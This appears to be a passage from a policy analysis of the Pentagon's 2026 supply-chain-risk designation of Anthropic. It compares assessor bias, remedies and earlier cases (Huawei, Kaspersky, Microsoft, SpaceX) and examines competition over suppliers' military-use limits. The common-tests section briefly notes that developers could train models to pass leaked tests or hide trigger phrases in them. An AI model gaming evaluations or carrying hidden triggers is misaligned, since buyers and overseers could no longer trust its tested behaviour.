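The harsh assessor's warnings are weak evidence of danger, but the suppliers he approves are nearly as safe as those a neutral assessor would approve. The dependent assessor's approvals provide little assurance, because a supplier he approves is almost as likely to be dangerous as one that nobody has checked.

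The harsh assessor catches 10 more dangerous suppliers than the neutral one and wrongly flags 450 more safe ones. That is still worthwhile if missing a dangerous supplier does at least 45 times as much harm as excluding a safe one, which is conceivable for software that helps to choose targets. But a department that wants more caution can instead tell a neutral assessor to flag suppliers on weaker evidence. The extra flags would then go to the suppliers with the most worrying test results, whereas a negotiator's extra flags are likely to go to the companies that bargain hardest.

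The same arithmetic applies when a supplier asks to be cleared. If the department declares the risk mitigated whenever a supplier signs the contract, and dangerous suppliers are as likely to sign as safe ones, then 10% of the cleared suppliers are dangerous. Signing removes any risk that came only from the contract terms, but in that case it gives the department no evidence about sabotage. If a neutral assessor clears the suppliers instead, 2.4% of those cleared are dangerous. Signing could even be evidence of danger, because a saboteur would accept any terms to get into the system. If every dangerous supplier signs but only half the safe ones do, 18% of those that sign are dangerous.

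Nobody knows the true share of dangerous AI suppliers, or how often Michael would flag a safe one. The example can't show that he was wrong about Anthropic, since a biased assessor is sometimes right. But it implies that evidence would help his case only if it were more common among dangerous suppliers than among safe ones. The opacity that Harlow described fails this test because, as Anthropic's lawyer replied, every frontier model is opaque. Ordinary security flaws may fail it too, since a December 2025 report by Britain's AI Security Institute, cited by Harris and Cho, found vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested.

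### A separate assessor

The simplest remedy is to give the assessment to someone who isn't negotiating, as the Pentagon's regulation already did on paper. Michael could still have supplied evidence about what Anthropic said in the talks, but another official would have decided how much it proved and could have asked the company for its side.

Suppose that, in the invented example, a neutral assessor re-examines the 630 suppliers that the harsh negotiator flagged, and makes mistakes independently of him. The assessor also flags 72 of the dangerous ones and 54 of the safe ones. Of the suppliers flagged by both, 57% are dangerous, compared with 14% of all those the negotiator flagged. The second check clears 486 safe companies, but also lets through 18 dangerous ones that the negotiator had caught. It also takes time and requires a second group of people who understand AI.

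An independent assessment would be hard to achieve inside the department. The intelligence under secretary also works for Hegseth, and an assessment ordered on 2 March would have started three days after Hegseth announced his conclusion. Other parts of the government complied within hours of the President's post. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", explained as "per POTUS". A separate assessor is therefore much more useful if the assessment begins before any senior official has taken a public position.

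An inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, is more independent of the Secretary. In August, lawmakers asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine its contract awards since January 2025 for possible corruption. Their *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) concerned firms with ties to President Trump and did not focus on AI. A similar inquiry could establish who assessed Anthropic and xAI and what interests they had. However, it would come months after the decisions, and an inspector general can recommend changes but cannot lift a designation.

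### The same tests for every supplier

A department that suspects that one company's model contains a hidden guardrail could run the same combat tasks on every model it is considering, and have staff grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. If Claude refused far more often than its rivals, Michael would have evidence that didn't depend on how Anthropic behaved in the negotiations. Replacing Claude would not solve the problem if all the models refused at about the same rate.

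Common tests face practical obstacles. Good combat tests are expensive to write and have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass them. Testers would have to repeat them for each new version, and versions change every few months. The tests might still miss a trigger phrase that a developer had hidden in its model. They would also delay replacement suppliers, which an official in a hurry to drop the existing one would not want.

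According to Harris and Cho, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government and AI companies would evaluate frontier models together. This may provide some of the means to compare models, but the comparison won't be fair if the company with the worst model stays out. The Pentagon could solve that problem for its own purchases by making the tests a condition of every contract.

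### Written criteria for mitigation

Before it designates a supplier as a risk, the department could write down what would persuade it to drop the designation. It would have to match each remedy to a danger. If the supplier forbids a certain use, the remedy might be a changed clause or a second supplier for that task. If the danger is tampering, the remedy might be for the department to control which versions it installs and have them tested by people with no connection to the supplier.

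Anthropic argued in Washington that Hegseth had failed to consider narrower purchasing decisions and limits on how the military runs the model. Michael declared in the California case that the department had considered milder measures but did not name any. A list of those measures written in advance would have made his claim easy to check.

Officials would lose some flexibility, and a hostile supplier could study the list, although the department could publish only the standard and keep the test questions secret. The department would also lose the ability to demand further concessions for clearance after the supplier had agreed to the first ones, which is the strongest argument for the list, at least from the supplier's side.

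### A review date, and reports to Congress

The yearly review under Section 4713 can leave the designation in place. A stricter rule would end the designation after a year unless a different official renewed it on new evidence. That official would have less reputation at stake in the original decision, and the supplier would know when its improvements might count.

If exclusions had an expiry date, an overworked office could let a justified one lapse, and a determined saboteur could wait for it to end. The supplier might also gain less than it hoped, because contractors that had spent six months replacing Claude would not want to reinstall it if the ban might return the following year.

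Congress was supposed to act as a check from the start, but when Hegseth's letters about the Section 3252 designation left out the alternatives, the committees did not ask him for more. A more useful report to Congress would identify who wrote the assessment, disclose whether that person had negotiated with the supplier, and include test results for the supplier's rivals. Members would be limited in what they could say publicly about classified evidence, and some would probably judge the company by their party's view of it. Still, an official who has to name the assessor may choose someone who did not negotiate with the supplier.

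Congress could also write the separation into law. In an October analysis for Congress, Harris and Cho left it to members to decide how much oversight these designations need. Restoring the intelligence under secretary's assessment to Section 3252 would help only a little, because a Secretary can use Section 4713 instead.

A more important change would be an amendment to Section 4713, which could bar anyone who has negotiated with a supplier in the past year from writing the risk assessment but still let them give evidence. Small agencies might struggle to find a second AI expert and would need to borrow one from elsewhere in government. In an emergency, the negotiator might be the only person who knew enough to act, so the law would probably have to let them exclude the supplier briefly while someone else checked their reasons.

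## Have governments judged risky suppliers differently when replacements were scarce?

Officials lose little by calling a supplier dangerous if they can easily buy from someone else. When they can't, they have a reason to find a way to tolerate the risk. Four earlier cases fit this idea reasonably well, but the Anthropic case fits poorly because Hegseth designated the company a risk before any rival could take over its classified work.

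### Huawei in Britain

Huawei, a Chinese company, makes equipment for phone and broadband networks. In Britain, private telecoms operators bought the equipment, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advised on the risk. So the British assessors were not negotiating Huawei's contracts, unlike Michael, who was negotiating Anthropic's.

They also had unusually good access to the product. Since 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury had examined the company's equipment for flaws. Huawei owned HCSEC, but the NCSC directed its work, and HCSEC staff needed the same clearance as intelligence officers. In 2018 it had 38 staff and completed 39 product evaluations. An oversight board reported each year on whether the arrangement was working. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was his deputy.

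The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence fell over time. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board told the government that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" any risks to national security. Two years later it could give only "limited assurance" of this. In its *Annual Report 2019*, it described further serious engineering faults and no material progress on the old ones.

Officials did not believe the Chinese state had caused the faults, according to the law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The fear of Beijing came from Chinese law, which could force Huawei to act against Britain, and from China's past cyber attacks on British interests, according to NCSC (2020) advice to operators.

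Operators had few alternatives to Huawei. The NCSC counted three major suppliers of mobile access equipment, which connects phones to the network: Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei. For fibre broadband, it counted only Nokia and Huawei.

In January 2020 British ministers chose to limit Huawei's role instead of ending it. In *Foreign Secretary's statement on Huawei*, Raab told Parliament that high-risk suppliers could have no part in the most sensitive network functions and at most 35% of the others. He called the shortage of suppliers a "market failure" and expected Huawei's share to shrink as new ones arrived. The NCSC explained that the cap balanced the danger from high-risk suppliers against the need for diverse supply. Diverse supply matters for security as well as commerce, because a single flaw can bring down a network that relies on one manufacturer.

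Huawei's large share of the British market made the company harder to remove, but it was also one of the NCSC's reasons for treating Huawei as high-risk.

Four months later the United States tightened its sanctions, cutting Huawei off from the American technology it used to design and make chips. The company would have to redesign its products with tools that nobody outside the company had tested. The NCSC therefore doubted the equipment, and it also doubted the mitigation because the sanctions might stop Huawei from sending products to the evaluation centre.

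The NCSC wrote that "in almost any other circumstance" it would have recommended excluding Huawei's new, redesigned equipment from both 5G mobile and fibre networks in Britain, but it gave that advice only where operators had enough alternatives. It told operators not to use the equipment in 5G networks, where Ericsson and Nokia remained as suppliers. A ban in fibre networks would have left only Nokia, so the NCSC proposed letting Huawei continue for a short transition while another supplier grew.

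This comparison is the best evidence in the four cases because the supplier, the sanctions, the assessor and the date were the same. It is imperfect because ministers also argued that fibre networks differed from 5G in technology and security, and Britain had been managing Huawei's presence in its fixed networks since 2005. But the NCSC did not claim that the fibre equipment was safer. It warned operators that it might fail to bring the risk in fibre networks under control, but still recommended accepting that risk for a while.

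Ministers went further than the NCSC had advised. They ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, although the NCSC was willing to keep managing the equipment already installed. In his *2020 Statement on Huawei*, Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, said that members of Parliament had wanted this commitment. He estimated that the January and July decisions together would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. He said that a quicker removal would risk disrupting mobile service.

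Even the long timetable proved difficult to meet. The UK government relaxed two interim deadlines because a few operators might otherwise have suffered outages (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). BT, the largest former state operator, still missed the later deadline for clearing its network core, although it had removed 99% of the equipment (Data Center Dynamics, *BT edges closer to Huawei removal from core network*). BT said the ban cost it £500 million (City AM, *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*). In January 2026, one industry analyst was still blaming the replacement work for London's poor 5G (Tarre, 2026, *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*).

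The ban has also made the original shortage worse. Light Reading's *Millions of Brits are still on a Huawei core* found that the UK was heading for 5G networks built mainly by Ericsson, and that Vodafone had made almost no progress in installing Samsung equipment at 2,500 sites.

### Kaspersky in the United States

Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer, and it sends suspicious ones back to its maker. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop using antivirus products from Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based company. The department pointed to ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and to Russian laws that could compel the company to help. It published no proof that Kaspersky had helped Russia spy on a federal agency.

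Kaspersky's software was easy to replace because several American companies sold antivirus products and Windows already included one. A Homeland Security official told Congress that November that only about 15% of agencies had found the software on their systems. Kaspersky valued its active federal licences at less than $54,000. Agencies had 30 days to find the software, 60 to make a plan and 90 to begin removing it, whereas British operators got seven years.

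In October 2017 Kaspersky offered to let outside experts inspect its source code. Britain had accepted a much more elaborate version of that remedy from Huawei, but Congress still banned Kaspersky's products across the federal government in December. In 2024 the Commerce Department stopped Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States.

There was a technical case for treating the two companies differently. Antivirus makers send out updates every day, so the code an inspector approves may be changed within days. The software in a phone mast changes far less often. Still, the government had almost nothing to lose by refusing Kaspersky's offer, and no reason to spend years finding out whether inspection could work.

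### Microsoft and the US government

Microsoft's failures did more proven damage to American security than anything the government had shown against Kaspersky. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They used a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that let them pose as legitimate users, to download about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department noticed the intrusion itself, using activity logs it had paid Microsoft extra for.

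These details come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. It had also waited months to correct an inaccurate public explanation after admitting the error to the board.

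Other companies sold cloud services, and the board found that some had security controls that Microsoft lacked. But alternatives were scarce, mainly because federal agencies already ran their email, documents and logins on Microsoft's products and switching would have taken a lot of work.

The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive publish a plan, with dates, for improving security, and suggested that the company pause new features until it had made substantial progress. It treated Microsoft's central position as a reason to demand higher standards rather than a reason for customers to leave.

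In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Pentagon rules required people handling sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who copied the engineers' commands into the system. According to ProPublica, the escorts did not always know enough to spot a harmful command. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon did not mention the company's operations in China or its foreign engineers.

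Hegseth called the risk unacceptable. According to ProPublica, he sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust", ordered an outside audit, and opened an investigation into whether the China-based engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about". The letter was milder than a cure notice, a formal warning that can lead to the end of a contract. Microsoft had already stopped using China-based engineers for this work, and the Pentagon then banned all its technology vendors from using them (Nextgov, *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*, 2025).

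Six months later the same Secretary designated Anthropic, partly because he had lost trust in the company and feared hidden changes to its software. He had a more concrete reason to worry about Microsoft, because people subject to Chinese law had worked on the Pentagon's systems for years, yet he chose an audit and a new rule. In his defence, Microsoft gave up the practice as soon as it became public, whereas Anthropic kept its two limits. It is also easier to enforce a rule about who may work on a system than one about what a model has learned.

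### "Not issuing an authorization"

The Microsoft case also includes written evidence that dependence affected an approval. Federal agencies rely on FedRAMP, a small office in the General Services Administration, to check the security of cloud products. In 2020, FedRAMP began reviewing GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. Its reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the software encrypts data moving between servers. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail, but FedRAMP never got enough of it from Microsoft.

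FedRAMP ended its review of Microsoft's GCC High in October 2023, after 480 hours of work, and told the company to start again. Microsoft objected, as did the Justice Department, which had used the product since 2020. A new team took up the review in 2024 but examined only two of the product's many services. It reported "a lack of confidence" in the system's overall security.

FedRAMP approved it anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions. In a summary that ProPublica obtained, the team wrote that "not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies" already using the product. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documents, that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams, and that it has since met the conditions.

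FedRAMP was neither the buyer nor a negotiator, so it already had the separation that Michael lacked. That did not protect it, because agencies could install GCC High during the review. By the end, refusing approval would have disrupted the Justice Department and much of the defence industry. A separate assessor therefore needs to finish before the buyer becomes dependent on the product, or at least be able to stop it from spreading. But under such a rule, agencies might have waited almost five years for GCC High.

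### SpaceX

SpaceX's case began with a quarrel rather than a security finding. On 5 June 2025, after Elon Musk had attacked President Trump's budget bill, Trump suggested saving money by cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft that NASA uses to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours, but a supplier that might cut off a service during an argument is a risk. Michael later feared something similar from Anthropic, though Musk had made his threat in public.

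The White House told the Pentagon and NASA to gather details of about $22 billion in SpaceX contracts so it would be ready to retaliate, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025) reports that a procurement official asked agencies to complete "scorecards" listing each contract's value and whether a viable competitor existed.

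In 2025, the US military had few alternatives to SpaceX for many of its launches. SpaceX had carried out 138 of the 145 American launches in 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program* (2025). Its main rival, United Launch Alliance, had won approval for its Vulcan rocket only in March 2025, after years of delay, and had not yet flown a Space Force mission on it. The Space Force had recently moved two satellites from Vulcan to SpaceX to clear a backlog. Blue Origin, the other approved company, was a newcomer.

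Officials concluded that most of the contracts were too important to cancel, and SpaceX later won more. In 2026 the Space Force awarded it $2.3 billion for a military communications network and $4.2 billion for satellites that track missiles and aircraft, according to *How SpaceX Became Embedded in America's War Machine*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. People familiar with the tracking project said the government had written its request to closely match what SpaceX could offer.

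The Pentagon has since tried to widen its choice of suppliers. In July 2026 it let two more start-ups compete for national security launches (Novelly, *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list*, 2026). In August it hedged its bet on SpaceX by giving three smaller companies contracts for tracking aircraft from space (Novelly, *Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking satellite bet with three smaller company contracts*, 2026).

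Adding companies to the list did not make more rockets available. By October SpaceX was planning to retire the Falcon 9 in favour of the larger Starship, which many military satellites don't fit. According to a Politico report summarised in *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026), the Space Force tried to book three future missions, but SpaceX declined and no other company offered. Booster problems had grounded Vulcan earlier in the year, and an explosion in May had damaged Blue Origin's only Florida launch pad. A senior Space Force official played down the danger.

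SpaceX appears to have changed rockets for a commercial reason, not to pressure anyone, but the Pentagon must still adapt its satellites or wait. *A Plan B for space*, an article in *The Conversation* by a scholar of space security, similarly argues that SpaceX's dominance gives it leverage because alternatives are limited, even if it acts in good faith. SpaceX's AI arm also supplies Grok to the Pentagon, so one of Anthropic's replacements comes from a supplier that the department already finds very hard to refuse.

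### The cases side by side

| Case | Risk | Alternatives | Cost of switching | Decision | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, British 5G | Poor engineering, and possible pressure from the Chinese state | Two other major suppliers | Up to £2 billion and two to three years' delay | 35% cap, then removal by 2027 | US sanctions, and pressure from Parliament |
| Huawei, British fibre | The same | One other major supplier | Reliance on a single company | New purchases allowed during a transition | The end of the transition, and a ban in 2022 on installing equipment affected by sanctions |
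| Kaspersky, US agencies | Possible Russian access to files | Many | Very low | Removal within months | Nothing; the ban later widened |
| Microsoft, US agencies | Proven security failures, and staff in China | Rival clouds, but agencies were deeply dependent | High, with no official total | Reforms, an audit and a staffing rule | No exclusion so far |
| SpaceX, US military and NASA | A threat to withdraw service during a political quarrel | Few rockets ready to fly | Delayed launches | Contracts kept, and new ones awarded | Efforts to add smaller rivals |

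When replacements were scarce in the British fibre decision and the GCC High review, officials thought the product was risky and used it anyway. That can be sensible, because losing a network or an email system is dangerous too. But it is hard to make clear to outsiders whether officials accepted a product because they thought it was safe or despite thinking it was risky. The NCSC published its reasons, including its doubts. FedRAMP put its doubts in a cover report for agencies, but GCC High still received the government's approval, which Microsoft could use to win more customers.

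### Other explanations

Nationality fits the outcomes about as well as scarcity does. Britain and the United States excluded a Chinese company, Huawei, and a Russian one, Kaspersky, while the United States kept two American suppliers. Considering nationality was partly reasonable, because Huawei and Kaspersky were subject to the laws of states that Western governments regarded as hostile. But nationality can't explain why Britain treated Huawei's 5G and fibre equipment differently on the same day, why FedRAMP's reviewers cited existing users when they approved GCC High, or why Anthropic, an American company, was designated.

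Scarcity can't explain why Britain changed its mind about 5G in 2020, because the operators had the same three suppliers in July as in January. The British government cited new US sanctions, while Fortune (2020) described ministers as finally giving in to pressure from Washington and from their own party. These accounts may both be right, since the US government both imposed the sanctions and applied pressure. The shortage of suppliers better explains the details of the decision, such as the exception for fibre and the seven years allowed for removal.

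Politics matters even more in the SpaceX case. Nobody had formally found the company to be a security risk, so the review shows that a lack of alternatives restrained a president's retaliation, not that it softened an assessor's judgment. Trump and Musk later repaired their relationship, which may have helped SpaceX win its 2026 contracts.

Microsoft and Kaspersky also posed different kinds of danger. Microsoft could move work away from China within weeks and improve its careless engineering, but Kaspersky could not stop being subject to Russian law. So officials might have treated Microsoft more gently even if both companies had been equally easy to replace.

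Four chosen cases can illustrate a pattern but not prove it. These are well known partly because their outcomes were dramatic, and a supplier that officials quietly dropped or kept would never have made the news. A proper test would need a list of every supplier a government had assessed and a count of the usable alternatives made before each decision, but much of that information is secret.

### Buyers outside the United States

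Armed forces in other countries depend on many of the same American companies but can't order those companies to keep serving them. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) noted that Musk's unpredictability had already led other governments to look for alternatives to SpaceX's satellites.

France has paid to maintain an alternative to SpaceX's Starlink. In June 2025 its armed forces ministry agreed to buy up to €1 billion of satellite communications over ten years from Eutelsat, a French company. The French state also led a rescue investment of about €1.35 billion, which made it Eutelsat's largest shareholder. Eutelsat had roughly 650 satellites in low orbit at the time, while Starlink had more than 7,000. Eutelsat was therefore a weaker replacement, but that may be enough if the aim is to have a fallback.

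France made a similar choice in AI. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that develops its own large language models. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to its models on infrastructure in France, under the supervision of the ministry's AI agency. The announcement came before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, so the agreement was not a response to that dispute.

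Events later in the year strengthened the case for it. A foreign defence ministry that had built its planning software on Anthropic's Fable 5 would have lost the model during the June shutdown because of a decision in Washington that it had no part in.

A domestic supplier can also become hard to replace, and the ministry would then face the hold-up problem with a French company instead of an American one, though at least that company would be under French law. The agreement also gives France a better outside option when it negotiates with American developers, if Mistral's models are good enough for the work. But France still depends on American hardware, because Mistral relies on chips from Nvidia, an American company whose exports Washington can restrict.

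## Does competition among suppliers weaken safety limits?

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon's classified work to companies that had agreed to all lawful uses. That outcome suggests that a supplier that forbids a use its competitors allow will generally lose the contract without preventing the use. Other suppliers can foresee this, so they drop their own limits before they lose any business, a pattern usually called a race to the bottom.

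The argument depends on the second supplier's model being good enough and ready in time. For much of 2026 neither was certain, so Anthropic's limits could have delayed a forbidden use. But there is no public evidence that the Pentagon had such a use planned, and a delay of a few months would be a small benefit compared with the harm of a designation.

### When a supplier should copy its rival

The earlier invented example shows when the race happens. The price is again fixed at 15 points, but Supplier A and Rival B now have equally good models. The buyer prefers a supplier without limits and will accept limits only if both suppliers insist on them. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning the contract. A winner that drops its limits loses 10 points through lost staff and customers, or 5 if few people mind.

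| A's choice | A's expected points if B keeps its limits | A's expected points if B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limits | 7.5 | 0 |
| Drop them, at a cost of 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Drop them, at a cost of 5 | 10 | 5 |

If dropping the limits lowers a supplier's payoff by 10, A does best by copying B. If both keep their limits or both drop them, neither gains by changing alone. A should keep its limits only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to keep its own.

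If dropping the limits means losing 5 points, A should still drop them whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each can expect 5 points, when each could have expected 7.5 if both kept their limits. This is a real race to the bottom, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Extra suppliers make it harder for any one supplier to keep its safety limits, because the buyer needs only one that will drop them. If each rival has an 80% chance of keeping its limits, the chance that three rivals all keep theirs is 51%, assuming they decide independently.

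### Two days in February

OpenAI's behaviour during the ultimatum looks at first like the copying version of the game. On the evening of 26 February, Sam Altman told his staff that the dispute had become an issue for the whole industry and that OpenAI also opposed mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was already insisting that OpenAI and Google also accept "all lawful purposes".

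The next morning Altman told CNBC that other companies "also independently agree" with the limits. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) noted that his stance could make it harder for the Pentagon to replace Anthropic. If every capable supplier had held to the limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without a frontier model.

The Decoder reports that by 10 p.m. that day Altman was on the phone with Emil Michael, settling the last details of OpenAI's own agreement. Any hope at Anthropic that its main rival would hold out therefore lasted about a day.

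OpenAI denies that it gave in. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported the company's claim that its deal had more safeguards than any other for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. Competition loosened the wording on weapons, but it also changed the kind of limit, since OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic's refusal may even have helped, because it gave OpenAI a public standard to measure itself against. But a buyer that has won the wording it wanted can then ask the supplier to remove its filters.

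### Looser policies since 2024

The large AI companies had begun to relax their military rules well before the Pentagon first asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses in September 2025. OpenAI's published policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. That November, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use to let American defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models. In February 2025, Google dropped the promise in its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons.

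wildemindpress, in *OpenAI’s Pentagon Sellout*, a hostile account published on Substack, describes OpenAI's part in this as a planned dismantling, carried out in stages to avoid mass resignations. The dates fit that story. They would also fit executives who had changed their minds about working with the military, perhaps because of the war in Ukraine or China's progress in AI. Three changes in 13 months, all in the same direction, are what a race to the bottom would produce, but they don't prove that one took place.

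It is also hard to tell how much protection the old policies gave. The Decoder reported that Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, says no leading AI company has a coherent policy on military use and that the terms are deliberately vague. A company with a vague policy can accept a new military use without revising it, so a count of published changes may understate how much the limits have weakened.

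### What refusing cost Anthropic, and what it gained

A supplier can afford to refuse if it wins business elsewhere. Claude's rise to the top of Apple's App Store suggests that refusing attracted some customers, and Harris and Cho cite reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's deal.

Anthropic also had little government business to lose. Apart from the Pentagon agreement, Harris and Cho found only one federal contract with the company in the public spending database, a State Department award for $18,960.

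The company's revenue more than tripled between February and May, but that doesn't show that refusing was profitable, since much of the growth probably had other causes, such as better models. The dispute also had commercial costs. In April, TechNet and three other trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that the government's actions had already led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

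A second company that refused would probably gain less than Anthropic did. Customers who wanted to reward a supplier for standing up to the Pentagon could already buy from Anthropic, and the second company would face the same threat of designation. The commercial reward is therefore a weak reason to expect a whole industry to refuse.

Employees can also make it harder for a company to drop its limits. Before OpenAI announced its deal, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same limits as Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed*. In March, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

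*OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that employees went back to court in June to warn the California judge about the risks of lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight.

None of this stopped either company from signing. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause on 2 March, but customers and journalists were complaining too, so it is unclear how much staff pressure contributed. In the example, staff pressure would have to push a supplier's loss from dropping the limits above 7.5 points before the supplier had any reason to hold out, even if its rival did too. A few hundred signatures at a company as large as Google may not be enough, though losing a few leading researchers might be.

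### Does a second supplier make the buyer gentler?

Competition could also protect limits by making the buyer less dependent on any one supplier. A defence department that relies on one company has a strong reason to force that company to do tasks its limits forbid. If several suppliers can do the work, the department can let one keep its limits and give the forbidden tasks to another.

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act fits this argument. He made it in February, when Claude had no ready replacement in classified work. He never carried it out, and compelling Anthropic made less sense as more models reached the classified network.

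Dependence on Anthropic does not explain the designation. In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, yet in November Michael was still calling Anthropic a risk. A department has reason to compel a supplier only if it needs the supplier's cooperation, but it can punish one it no longer needs. As Anthropic's rivals improved, the Pentagon may even have had less to lose by punishing it.

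Threats of this kind could also reduce the number of suppliers. TechNet and the other associations warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk. The companies most committed to their safety limits would presumably leave first, leaving the Pentagon to choose among suppliers that cared less about them. Eight companies signed classified agreements two months after the designation, so suppliers don't appear to be leaving in large numbers so far. Smaller firms that quietly decided not to bid would be much harder to count.

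### The civilian contract clause

The government also tried to extend the any-lawful-use term to civilian agencies. On 6 March, a week after Hegseth's announcement, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause for AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft required the supplier to grant an irrevocable licence to use its system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, and it prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

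But the draft did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so they could apparently have kept refusals that came from training, though they would have had to remove any that came from a separate filter. If the Pentagon had used the same wording, it would have affected OpenAI's filters more than Claude's trained behavior, even though Claude's training was one of the government's main complaints against Anthropic.

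Contractors objected strongly, and GSA dropped both provisions in a revised draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the new licence covered only the purposes in each contract. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for further changes.

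GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reported that it applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. For now it is a "class deviation", so GSA can use it as policy before completing the formal rulemaking, during which the public will have another chance to comment. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, reported that GSA also planned to add the clause to its government-wide schedule of long-term contracts in November.

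Suppliers won some concessions, but the final clause still overrides a supplier's own commercial terms where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A company that wants to rule out a particular use would therefore be wise to negotiate that restriction into the contract instead of relying on its standard usage policy.

The clause also gives the government some protection against changes in the model. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a supplier has seven days to disclose a material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes the model perform worse. The government can suspend use of the model at any time.

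The industry did better against GSA than Anthropic did against the Pentagon, although many of its objections were about data, ownership and foreign components more than safety. Companies were commenting on a draft that would bind all of them, so none could win a contract by accepting it first. GSA also had less reason to insist, because it was not in a wartime dispute with a single supplier.

### Why suppliers cannot simply agree on limits

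American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, as they did over the GSA clause. It is much stricter when they agree on what they will sell. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main law against cartels, covers group boycotts as well as price fixing, as ProMarket explained in an article about an AI safety alliance. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised one another to refuse any military contract without a ban on mass surveillance, the government could call that a boycott.

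If AI companies jointly refused to loosen their safety limits for the military, an antitrust case against them would have a precedent. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. AI companies could reply that they were not asking for money, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk.

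Suppliers that agree on safety limits may violate antitrust law even if they intend to protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected public safety. One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

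AI companies can attract a legal claim by doing little more than voicing support for a slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of frontier models until safety research caught up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded favourably the same day. On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

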